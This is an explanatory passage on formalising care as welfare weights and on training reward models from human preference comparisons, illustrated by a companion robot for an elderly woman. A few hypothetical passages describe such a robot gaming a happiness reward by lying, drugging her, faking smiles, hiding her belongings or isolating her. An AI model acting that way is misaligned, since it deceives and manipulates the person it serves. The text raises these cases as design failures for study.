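Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, reach the same conclusion under a different condition. For two people whose feelings enter as simple weights, it requires only that *ab* be less than 1. One person can then love or hate very strongly if the other's feeling is weak or has the opposite sign. They also explain that earlier economists found waste even among people who care for each other because their models, such as Kenneth Arrow's model of gift-giving, let people affect each other through actions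 as well as feelings. If the sisters shared a kitchen, for example, one who hated the other enough could spoil her soup, so what they can do to each other matters at least as much as how they feel.

### Love as an angle

Social psychologists often describe concern for others as an angle, called social value orientation. They plot a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and other people's on the vertical axis, and the angle is the direction the person would like to move. At 0° only the person's own payoff counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only other people's count. Below 0° the person wants others to do badly.

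In one common version, the utility is cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × the others' average payoff, where φ is the angle. Dividing by cos φ gives the familiar formula with λ = tan φ, so the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 correspond to angles of about 14° and 34°. One advantage of the angle is that it can represent someone who gives their own payoff no weight, with φ = 90°, whereas λ would have to be infinite.

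In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) gave small learning agents such angles as targets. Each agent received its own reward minus a penalty for the gap between its target angle and the angle of the rewards the group had received. If an agent earned 3 and the others earned 3 on average, the observed angle was 45°. If it earned nothing and the others earned something, the angle was 90°. An agent with a target of 90° was therefore penalized whenever its own share was more than negligible.

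Each population had thirty agents, and five at a time played one of two games for 1,000 steps. In both games, an apple was worth 1 point. In HarvestPatch, apples grew back only if others remained nearby, so a greedy group could permanently destroy a patch. In Cleanup, apples grew only if an agent left the orchard to clean a river, which earned nothing. The table gives each group's average total reward and an equality score, where 1 means equal shares and 0 means one agent got everything.

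| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that aimed for equal rewards earned almost nothing in Cleanup, hardly more than selfish ones. This may be partly because a target of 45° is satisfied even when everyone is equally poor. Populations of pure altruists earned far more in total, but a few agents received most of it. McKee and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that apples help the group only if somebody eats them, but every agent was trying to avoid eating them. Most agents ended up serving the others, while a minority took the rewards against their own target. Mixed populations shared rewards more evenly,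 and in Cleanup they also earned the most.

These results come from only four populations for each uniform setting. The experimenters had set the penalty's strength to whatever gave altruistic populations the highest total, which favours the altruists in a comparison of totals but can't explain why they shared so badly. The experiment stopped at 0°, so it didn't test hostile agents.

### The lovers' dilemma

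Two pure altruists can leave each other worse off. For example, two lovers on a cold walk each have a coat that fits. If both keep their coats, each gets a payoff of 3. If one gives their coat to the other, the giver gets 0 and the other, who now has two coats, gets 5. If both give, each ends up with a coat that doesn't fit and gets 1.

Two selfish walkers would keep their coats and get 3 each. A pure altruist cares only about the other's payoff. Giving raises that payoff from 3 to 5 if the other keeps their coat, and from 0 to 1 if the other gives. Two pure altruists therefore both give and get 1 each. They fail even by their own standard, because the person each of them loves would have had 3 if both had kept their coats.

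Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, call this the lovers' dilemma. They write utility as (1 − *Q*) × own payoff + *Q* × the other's payoff, so *Q* is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a pure altruist. Swapping the two unequal payoffs, here 5 and 0, and replacing *Q* with 1 − *Q* leaves the players' incentives unchanged. Pure altruists with coats therefore have the same incentives as selfish robots at the charging point.

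Equal concern solves both games. With λ = 1 (equivalent to *Q* = 1/2), keeping the coat is worth 6 against a keeper and 5 against a giver, while giving it away is worth 5 and 2. In Szabó and Szolnoki's simulations, players on a grid who weighed both payoffs equally settled into the arrangement with the highest total payoff, as long as they made few random choices. Raising the weight further can do harm, so a designer can't assume that a larger weight on Ana's welfare makes a better companion.

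### Fairness and changes of sign

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different kind of concern, called inequity aversion. For two people it is

utility = own payoff − α × (how far behind) − β × (how far ahead)

where α and β are usually positive. Suppose a robot at the charging point has 0.5 for both. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3, and defecting is worth 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so it cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5 and defecting is worth 1, so it defects. The robot repays consideration with consideration and greed with greed. No fixed λ can do this here, because the weight would have to be above 2/3 and below 1/4 at once.

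When this robot is ahead, the formula rearranges to 0.5 × its own payoff + 0.5 × the other's, which amounts to λ = 1. When it is behind, the formula rearranges to 1.5 × its own payoff − 0.5 × the other's, which amounts to λ = −1/3. With the same α and β, the robot is therefore benevolent towards a neighbour who has less and malevolent towards one who has more.

Economists have usually assumed that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Stanley and his co-authors found the reverse in their participants' choices, though the participants expected other people to mind being behind more.

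*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines altruism and fairness in one formula, a kind of average with an adjustable exponent. With equal weights and an exponent of 1, payoffs of 5 and 1 count as 3, the same as payoffs of 3 and 3. With an exponent of −1, 5 and 1 count as only 1.67. Agents trained this way on versions of the two apple games earned more in total than selfish or inequity-averse agents, and shared it more equally. This gives some support to the idea that the trouble with McKee's altruists was that they lacked concern for who gets what.

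### Estimating altruism and other people's rewards

Someone's λ can be hard to infer from their behaviour. A man who carries Ana's shopping every Tuesday may care about her, or he may just enjoy the walk. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) model each agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average of the others' intrinsic rewards. They ask when behaviour reveals both the intrinsic reward and λ, which is a special case of inferring rewards from choices.

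Villin and Dimitrakakis propose observing the same agents in different groups. If the man stops carrying when his companion dislikes being helped, he probably wasn't carrying for the sake of the walk. They prove that observing each agent in two groups can determine its intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if the groups differ enough in how they change the consequences of the agent's actions. Under the same conditions, not knowing the agents' altruism levels adds no further ambiguity.

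They tested their methods on random games and on a simulated kitchen with antisocial cooks. Their approach recovered both the rewards and the altruism levels, and they could then generate behaviour at altruism levels no cook had shown. Methods that mix rewards and altruism sometimes produced hostile behaviour when set to produce altruism. This makes sense because an agent that mistakes a cook's spite for his personal taste will try to help him by being spiteful. The approach assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that λ is the same for every partner.

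In practice a robot can't read Ana's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own rewards and applies that prediction to what it sees happen to others, so it estimates what it would have earned in their place. In three games, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest, the best of these agents earned more in total than agents with no social preference. In Cleanup and a game about escaping from a room, they matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards.

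All agents in the main experiments liked the same things, so the method looks safer than it would be in Ana's flat. If the robot's own reward comes from quiet and a full battery, it will judge that Ana benefits from a silent evening beside a power socket, and a larger λ would make it arrange more such evenings.

Designers can also write the weights into a language model's training examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated too much in economic games and responded too little to the payoffs. They computed the best choices for two kinds of player and trained a separate copy of the model on each player's choices. One player was purely self-interested. The other also considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which is a moral concern but not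 a weight on anyone's welfare.

The two models differed on a question outside the games. Both favoured self-driving cars that save the most lives, but the self-interested model became less willing to buy one when family members would be the passengers at risk. The moral model gave the same answer whoever was in the car. The self-interested model's answers were thus closer to those of a loving relative, although its training had not rewarded concern for anyone else.

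### Rewarding machines for human happiness

In a slide titled *What is This Thing Called Love?*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building something like λ into machines from the start. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire these judgements into intelligent machines as "innate emotional values". These machines would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when people are unhappy. They would also learn to predict people's future happiness and quality of life.

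Hibbard saw that the method of combining people's happiness into one number matters. If three people have happiness levels of 8, 6 and 1, the average is 5, and a machine could raise it to 7 by killing the third person. He therefore rejected a single value for average happiness and wanted the machine to value people as a mother values every child. He also wanted machines to "leave us alone when we want".

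The main objection, as with a point per smile, is that a machine can produce the signs of happiness without the happiness. Besides lying about her daughter's visit, the robot could drug Ana or hold a photograph of a smile up to the camera. A better recogniser would reject the photograph, but it would still judge happiness by outward signs. Hibbard's emphasis on prediction is a partial answer. A robot that looks a day ahead would predict that Ana will cry when the daughter it promised doesn't come, so it would expect to lose more reward from the lie than it gained. Prediction doesn't help if she never discovers the lie or if the drug keeps working.

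Negative reinforcement for unhappiness raises a problem even when the recogniser identifies emotions correctly. If Ana weeps over her husband's photograph, the robot loses points, and it could stop losing them by hiding the photograph. Hibbard's last condition might protect her, since she wants to be left alone with her grief. But that condition is a separate rule that doesn't follow from rewarding happy faces.

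### What a weight leaves out of love

Love is usually for a particular person. Suppose an hour's company is worth 6 to Ana and 10 to the man downstairs. A robot that gives their welfare equal weight will go downstairs. Its designers can keep it with Ana by giving her a weight of 1 and the man a weight of 0.5, so that her hour counts for 6 and his for 5. But if the value of his hour rises to 13, it counts for 6.5 and the robot leaves her. With any finite weight on Ana's welfare, a large enough benefit to someone else will outweigh hers. Human love may have such a limit too, but people who love someone don't usually treat a needier stranger as a replacement.

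A weight on welfare also gives no special status to the other person's choices. Suppose Ana refuses to use a walking frame because she thinks it makes her look old. If the designers measure her welfare by her risk of falling, the robot has a reason to hide her walking stick so that she must use the frame, and a larger λ strengthens that reason. Economists call concern for others nonpaternalistic when it follows the other person's own utility, as it does in Ray and Vohra's games. On that approach Ana's dislike of the frame counts, but only as one quantity among others, and the robot could also score well by pressing her until she stopped minding. Someone who respects Ana may think she is wrong about the frame and still leave the decision to her.

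Finally, people who love someone usually want to be loved back. Jamison describes a model by the economist David Levine in which a player's weight on someone else depends partly on that person's weight on the player. For example, a robot's weight on Ana might be 0.2 plus half of her weight on the robot. If hers is 0.6, the robot's is 0.5, and if hers is −0.6, the robot's is −0.1. But this rule gives the robot no reason to want Ana's affection. To give it one, the designers would have to reward the affection itself, and the robot could then earn points by flattering her or keeping her other visitors away.

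A negative weight also captures only part of hate. It makes an agent better off whenever the other person is worse off, which fits cruelty and some kinds of revenge. But a man who hates his former landlord may just want never to see him again, and would go to no trouble to make him unhappy.

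## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Instead of writing a formula for kindness, such as a weight on welfare, designers can learn a reward from human judgements. Suppose Ana tells her robot, "My sister and I have stopped speaking," and its language model generates three possible replies:

- Warm: "I'm sorry. Do you miss her?"
- Flat: "Many siblings go through periods without contact."
- Hostile: "Good riddance. She sounds horrible."

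Developers turn judgements of such replies into scores by writing instructions for raters, recording the raters' choices and fitting a reward model to most of those choices. They test the reward model on the rest, then tune the language model to write replies that score well.

### Instructions and raters

InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, is a well-documented early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare replies. The company chose people who did well on a screening test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful text. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

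The instructions given to raters can determine which reply gets the higher score. Suppose Ana asks for help with a cruel letter to her sister, and one reply contains the letter while the other is a refusal. When OpenAI collected training data, it prioritized helpfulness to the user, so a rater would have had reason to choose the letter. In the final evaluations, it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which would have given the same rater reason to choose the refusal.

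Raters also need a definition of hatefulness that they can apply. OpenAI first asked them whether a reply was potentially harmful, but they had to guess how customers would use the text. It therefore replaced that question with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. Narrow questions are easier to answer consistently, but they don't cover all hostility. For example, "Good riddance" is unkind to Ana's sister but doesn't denigrate a protected class.

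Developers must also decide who rates the replies. They can use contractors, whom they can screen and train but who don't know Ana. Or they can ask Ana, who knows whether a reply comforted her but may favour a robot that always takes her side. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert asks whether judgements from paid workers carry over to the people who use the product, and whether raters follow the instructions or their own values. Outsiders can seldom check, because companies rarely publish the instructions they give raters.

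A language model can also judge which of two responses is better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two messages to a friend who has lost his job. The AI judge preferred the more upbeat message, but a human critic faulted it for "toxic positivity" because it told the friend that everything happens for a reason and that he shouldn't stress too much.

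A choice alone doesn't include such reasons. With only two options, a judge can also choose correctly for a bad reason, and Wang and colleagues report that 20–30% of AI judges' correct choices came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from a human's, so some of these critiques may have made sound points that the human hadn't raised. When they trained judges to match both human critiques and human choices, the judges chose more accurately. But written critiques are expensive to collect, and most datasets contain only the choices.

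### Comparisons, ratings and ties

Raters can grade each reply separately or compare replies. With grades, a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a generous rater's 4. Comparisons avoid this problem, but they can't show that both replies are bad. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps any grades as extra information.

OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine replies at a time, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Because comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset. They processed all the comparisons from a prompt together instead. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that they also averaged the loss over those comparisons so that prompts with more replies wouldn't count for more.

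Some developers let raters declare a tie. Lambert's lecture contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale, without a tie, that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Without a tie option, a rater who sees no difference between two replies has to guess which to favour. If everyone guesses, the result is close to 50–50, just as it would be with two equal groups of raters who had strong, opposite preferences.

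Both scales also record how much better the preferred reply is, but most developers keep only which reply the rater chose. The usual formula also leaves out ties, although *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) develops a version of preference training that includes them. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button doesn't need a second reply, so it would be practical in Ana's kitchen, but each press provides very little information.

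### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs the score. They train it with the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

| Gap between the scores | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

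Suppose 73% of raters prefer the warm reply to the flat one, and 88% prefer the flat reply to the hostile one. Scores of 1, 0 and −2 fit both results. They also predict that 95% will prefer the warm reply to the hostile one, which the developers can check. If the true figure is 80%, no three scores fit all three results.

These scores are measured in log-odds of a choice. A preference of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. At 88%, the odds are a little over 7 to 1, and the logarithm is about 2. A gap of 2 therefore means that raters choose one reply more consistently than with a gap of 1, not that they like it twice as much.

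Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the rater's choice)

If the warm reply scores 1 more than the flat one, the loss is 0.31 for a rater who chose the warm reply and 1.31 for a rater who chose the flat one. If 73 of 100 raters chose the warm reply, the average loss is 0.58. A gap of 0 would give 0.69 and a gap of 2 would give 0.67, so training settles on a gap near 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the general case, in which training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match how often people chose each item.

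If all hundred raters choose the warm reply, widening the gap between the two replies' rewards always lowers the loss, so the comparison sets no upper limit on the gap. Its final size depends on when training stops and what the network learns from other examples. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

### Positive scores for bad replies

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score for Ana's prompt leaves every prediction the same. The scores 1, 0 and −2 become 11, 10 and 8. Since raters compare replies to the same prompt, the constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt.

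All the replies to a prompt could therefore be bad and still score above zero. Suppose the language model produced only "Good riddance", "She never liked you" and "You probably deserved it". Raters would still prefer some of these to others, and scores of 11, 10 and 8 could fit their choices perfectly. Three kind replies could just as well score −8, −10 and −11. The comparisons also don't show that a reply about Ana's sister that scores 3 is better than a reply about lunch that scores 2.

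OpenAI shifted all the reward scores for InstructGPT so that the replies its contractors had written averaged 0. A positive score then meant that a reply scored above that average. Because the shift is the same for every prompt, it can't correct a constant that differs from prompt to prompt.

### Strong feelings and divided raters

A gap in scores measures how consistently people choose, which can be very different from how much they care. Suppose two replies to Ana are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. If 97% of raters slightly prefer the correct one, the gap is 3.5. Now suppose one reply urges Ana to ring her sister and another urges her to cut off contact. If 55% of raters strongly prefer the first and 45% just as strongly prefer the second, the gap is 0.2. The spelling mistake produces a gap about seventeen times as large as the advice does, even though the raters care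 more about the advice.

Disagreement can also change which reply scores highest. Suppose 60% of raters put "Ring her tonight" first, "Families can be difficult" second and "You owe her nothing" last. The other 40% put "Families can be difficult" first, "You owe her nothing" second and "Ring her tonight" last. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.3 for "Families can be difficult", 0 for "Ring her tonight" and −1.2 for "You owe her nothing".

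| First reply | Second reply | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring her tonight | Families can be difficult | 60% | 42% |
| Ring her tonight | You owe her nothing | 60% | 78% |
| Families can be difficult | You owe her nothing | 100% | 82% |

Most raters think "Ring her tonight" is the best of the three, but "Families can be difficult" gets the highest score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why. With unlimited data and complete freedom to choose each score, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here uses the average share of raters who prefer a reply to each alternative. "Families can be difficult" wins 40% of its comparisons with "Ring her tonight" and 100% with the third reply, an average of 70%, while "Ring her tonight" averages 60%. The loss is lowest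 when the model predicts the right average for every reply, even if its prediction for each pair is wrong.

This rule favours replies that few people strongly object to. This helps when a majority enjoys a joke that a minority finds hateful, because the minority's objections lower the joke's score. The traditional criticism is that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones. For example, a companion that only told Ana that families can be difficult would give her little comfort.

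Some developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The learned reward then ranks the replies by how many pairs each one wins, so "Ring her tonight" comes first. But a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote.

The scores also depend on which replies the raters saw. If the developers leave out "You owe her nothing", "Ring her tonight" scores 0.4 higher than "Families can be difficult", so removing the least popular reply reverses the order of the other two. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how developers sample replies. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Even if nobody's opinion changed, adding several paraphrases of "You owe her nothing" would raise "Families can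 be difficult" even further above "Ring her tonight".

### Testing the scores

Developers test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training. They usually measure accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the rater's choice the higher score. OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that these models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of raters in the remaining group with 69.6%. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which raters agreed with each other. The small drop for new raters is evidence that the models hadn't just learned individual tastes, although OpenAI had selected all these raters with the same screening test.

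Accuracy doesn't test whether the gaps between scores are the right size. Scores of 1, 0 and −2 give the same accuracy as scores of 100, 0 and −200, but under the second set almost no one would choose the flat reply over the warm one. A calibration test can detect gaps that are too large or too small. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it predicts a 73% preference, raters make the predicted choice 73% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers group similar predictions, compare each group's average prediction with how often raters made the predicted choice, and average the differences. If a model predicts 88% for a hundred pairs and is right about 75 of them, its error for that group is 13 percentage points.

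In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model must pick the best of four replies. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though not always. Calibration was most closely related to accuracy on safety questions and on detecting off-topic replies, and least closely on mathematics and on following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that this is because a small error can ruin a mathematical answer, while safety is more a matter of degree. Because the benchmark has designated best answers, the test measures whether a model's confidence is justified, but not whether it can predict how people would split when they disagree.

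### Margins and grades

Developers have tried to restore some of the information that a bare choice leaves out. One method subtracts a margin from the gap before computing the loss, so that the network has to separate some pairs by more than others. For example, if raters gave the chosen reply 5 out of 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin is 5 − 2 = 3. The network then needs a gap of 4 to get the loss it would otherwise get with a gap of 1. Meta used margins for Llama 2, but Lambert notes that Meta dropped them for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished.

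Collecting the extra ratings costs money, so *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calculates the margin from the reward model itself. The margin is larger when the model assigns a higher probability, word by word, to the chosen reply than to the rejected one. The paper developed this method for chatbots that play characters, and reports a 13% improvement over ordinary Bradley-Terry training in ranking replies. However, this margin reflects the model's confidence, not how strongly any rater felt.

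Margins change the gaps but still leave the zero arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this by having the reward model give a probability to each grade from 1 to 9. The score is the average grade. If the model gives a reply a 50% chance of an 8 and a 50% chance of a 2, the score is 5, the same as for a reply that is certain to get a 5. Developers can tell the two replies apart by looking at the probabilities.

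The basic version uses only comparisons for training. A fuller version also uses replies labelled bad, normal or good, and training pushes their grades towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. One test compared the models' confidence with labels checked by people and by GPT-4o. The calibration error was 26.72% for the language model before this training, 10.62% for the basic version and 5.18% for the fuller version.

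The researchers also scored 100 replies that experts had judged good and 100 they had judged bad. Even the basic version generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below, probably because it uses the language model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, which already reflect the pattern in ordinary text that a 9 is a better rating than a 2. The fuller version moved good replies into the 7–9 range and bad ones into the 1–3 range.

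The same researchers compared the methods on role-playing replies, using an average of four accuracy measures:

| Training method | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Grades from comparisons | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Grades with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The gains in ranking are modest, and on general benchmarks the quality labels sometimes made results slightly worse. The researchers blame errors in those labels, most of which an AI produced and people lightly corrected. Still, developers can use grades to see that all three replies to Ana are bad, if somebody has first decided what counts as bad.

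### Tuning a language model on the scores

Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to tune the language model. They look for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved. It is the average, over replies from the new model, of ln(new probability / original probability), so it is 0 if nothing has changed. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

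Suppose the original model gives the warm, flat and hostile replies probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, their scores are 1, 0 and −2, and β is 1. If the model stays as it is, the average score is −0.4 and there is no penalty. If it always gives the warm reply, the average score is 1, but the penalty is ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61, so the total is −0.61, which is worse than no change. The best policy is somewhere in between.

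There is an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in compact form:

new probability ∝ original probability × *e*^(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. For the warm reply, 0.2 × *e*¹ = 0.54. The flat reply stays at 0.5 and the hostile one falls to 0.3 × *e*⁻² = 0.04. The total is 1.08, which gives the probabilities in the third column:

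| Reply | Original | β = 1 | β = 1, scores doubled | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.9999 |
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Hostile | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.003 | almost 0 |

The size of the scores therefore affects how far the model moves. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the effect of a score of 2 depends on β. Multiplying the scores by −1 would make the hostile reply the most likely, with a probability of 0.79.

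Whether a reply becomes more likely depends on how its score compares with the other replies' scores, not on its sign. With β at 1, a reply gains probability only if its score is above ln(1.08), or about 0.08, so a reply with a score of +0.05 would become less likely. Adding 10 to all the scores raises this threshold to 10.08 but leaves the probabilities the same. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) proves that, in a closely related kind of training, adding any constant that depends only on the prompt also leaves the probabilities the same. If all the replies are hostile, tuning makes the least hostile ones more likely.

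*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that this kind of tuning only reweights replies that the original model could already give. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever its score. Very rare replies are also hard to bring out. With β at 1, a comforting reply that starts at one in a million needs to score about 14 points higher than every other reply to reach a probability of one half. Developers who want that reply may do better to write examples of it first, as OpenAI's contractors did.

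A small β also magnifies mistakes in the reward model, as Halpern and colleagues warn. "Families can be difficult" scored only 0.3 more than "Ring her tonight", though most raters preferred the second. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the first reply relative to the second by *e*³, or about 20.

The formula describes an ideal result that real training only approaches. OpenAI applied the penalty at each token and, for the final InstructGPT models, mixed in some of the original pretraining to keep the models from getting worse at other tasks. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. The effect on hateful text was much smaller. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 and produced only slightly less toxic text on a dataset designed to elicit it. On customers' prompts, replies that denigrated a protected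 class were too rare to show a significant difference.

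## How trained reward models score love, freedom and hate

A reward model can score any text, including words that no rater compared. Developers can therefore check whether "love" and "hate" get opposite scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of ten reward models that anyone can download.

### Scoring every one-word answer

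The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model scores replies but doesn't write them, so the researchers supplied every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, one at a time, and sorted the tokens by score. Six of the reward models started as versions of Llama 3, a Meta language model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and four as versions of Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. The tokens include English words, word fragments, text in other languages, emoji and pieces of code. "Love" and "LOVE" are different tokens, so they get different scores.

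The search scores every token in the vocabulary, so it is certain to find the model's highest-scoring one-token answer. Answers from a chatbot are less reliable evidence because they vary between runs and may include refusals. But the method can't go much beyond one token, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. All ten were therefore good at picking the reply that people had judged better.

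### Love, freedom and fragments of code

Two of the models come from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. In the Gemma model, "LOVE" has the highest score, 4.56, and "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own) score nearly as high. In the Llama model, "freedom" has the highest score, 3.36, and "LOVE" gets 3.25.

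Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.11 implies that 53% of raters would choose "freedom" over "LOVE". The predicted share rises to 75% when "love" is written in lower case, because it then scores only 2.28.

The models differ even more in what they score lowest. The Gemma model gives its lowest scores to slurs, "Hitler" and words for sexual violence. The Llama model gives its lowest score, −11.43, to ".assertFalse", a command that programmers use in software tests. If someone multiplied the Llama model's scores by −1 to make it favour the opposite of freedom, ".assertFalse" would become its top answer.

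The average score over all the tokens that the models share runs from about −30 to +17:

| Reward model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Gemma, first version | −30.4 | 3.5 |
| Skywork, on Gemma, second version | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| "freedom" first, on Llama | −6.8 | 1.6 |
| "LOVE" first, on Gemma | −5.3 | 1.4 |
| ArmoRM, on Llama | 0.03 | 0.03 or less |
| QRM, on Llama | 16.6 | 3.1 |

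Training reward models on comparisons leaves the zero point of their scores arbitrary, so even two versions of the same Skywork model have averages 21 points apart. Nearly every token scores above zero in QRM, including insults and code, and below zero in the first Skywork model, including compliments. Gaps between scores are also hard to compare across models, since a gap of 0.1 is at least three standard deviations in ArmoRM but about a thirtieth of a standard deviation in the first Skywork model.

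Ranks and standard deviations are safer to use than raw scores. "LOVE" is 7.0 standard deviations above its model's average, and "freedom" is 6.3 above the other model's average. These figures compare each word with a vocabulary made up largely of fragments and code, so a word that names a value can stand out easily.

### The best thing and the worst thing

Christian and colleagues compared reward-model scores for tokens as answers to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" and to the same question about the best thing. They found that one ranking is not the reverse of the other, as it would be if a reward model placed love and hate on a single scale. Some tokens score well on one question and badly on the other, as expected. Many score badly on both, chiefly code, slurs and the names of groups of people. A few score well on both, such as "depends", "impossible" and "sonder".

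The researchers also ranked the tokens by the difference between the two scores, and this ranking looks more like a scale from good to bad. In the model that puts "LOVE" first, "happy", "joyful" and "love" are at one end and "hatred", "cruelty" and "warfare" are at the other. But one Llama model has "pizza" at the top, and "hate" or "hatred" is among the twenty lowest tokens in only five of the ten models. Words for war, abuse and disease are more common among the lowest tokens.

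In the three largest models, all built on Gemma, "love" isn't among the twenty tokens with the biggest difference, though "joy", "bliss" and "peace" are. It is among the twenty with the biggest sum, along with "subjective" and "undefined". These models rank "love" above "joy" as the greatest thing, and their scores for "greatest" and "best" agree closely, so "love" must also score higher than "joy" as the worst thing. This may be because the models learned from human writing that love can ruin people, or because they rarely give the word a low score, but the scores can't show which.

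The researchers also tested how well the models distinguish degrees of good and bad. They used a list of words that people had graded from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive), and fitted one line to the positive words and another to the negative ones. The slope of each line is how much the reward changes per grade. When the question asked for the greatest thing, the slope was steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models, and the average difference was larger than chance would easily explain (*t*(9) = 2.6, *p* < 0.05). When it asked for the best thing, the slope was steeper for positive words in nine models. When it asked for the worst thing, negative words scored higher and had the steeper slope on average, but only five models showed the effect clearly. When the question is positive, a model with a steeper slope for positive words might separate "devoted" from "pleasant" quite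 well but barely separate "irritable" from "hateful".

Christian and colleagues suggest that one contributing factor may be that developers ask raters which of two replies is better, never which is worse. People can answer these questions inconsistently, even though one answer should determine the other. For example, when offered an exciting holiday with serious drawbacks and a dull one without any, people tend to pick the exciting one both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The researchers didn't train a reward model on "worse" choices, so their suggestion remains a guess.

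### Common words, names of groups and human rankings

More common words also scored significantly higher in all ten models for the best thing, eight for the greatest and seven for the worst. This could be partly because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word is, the effect was significant in two models for the best thing, five for the greatest and eight for the worst. The evidence that frequency itself raises scores is therefore strong for the worst thing but weak for the best.

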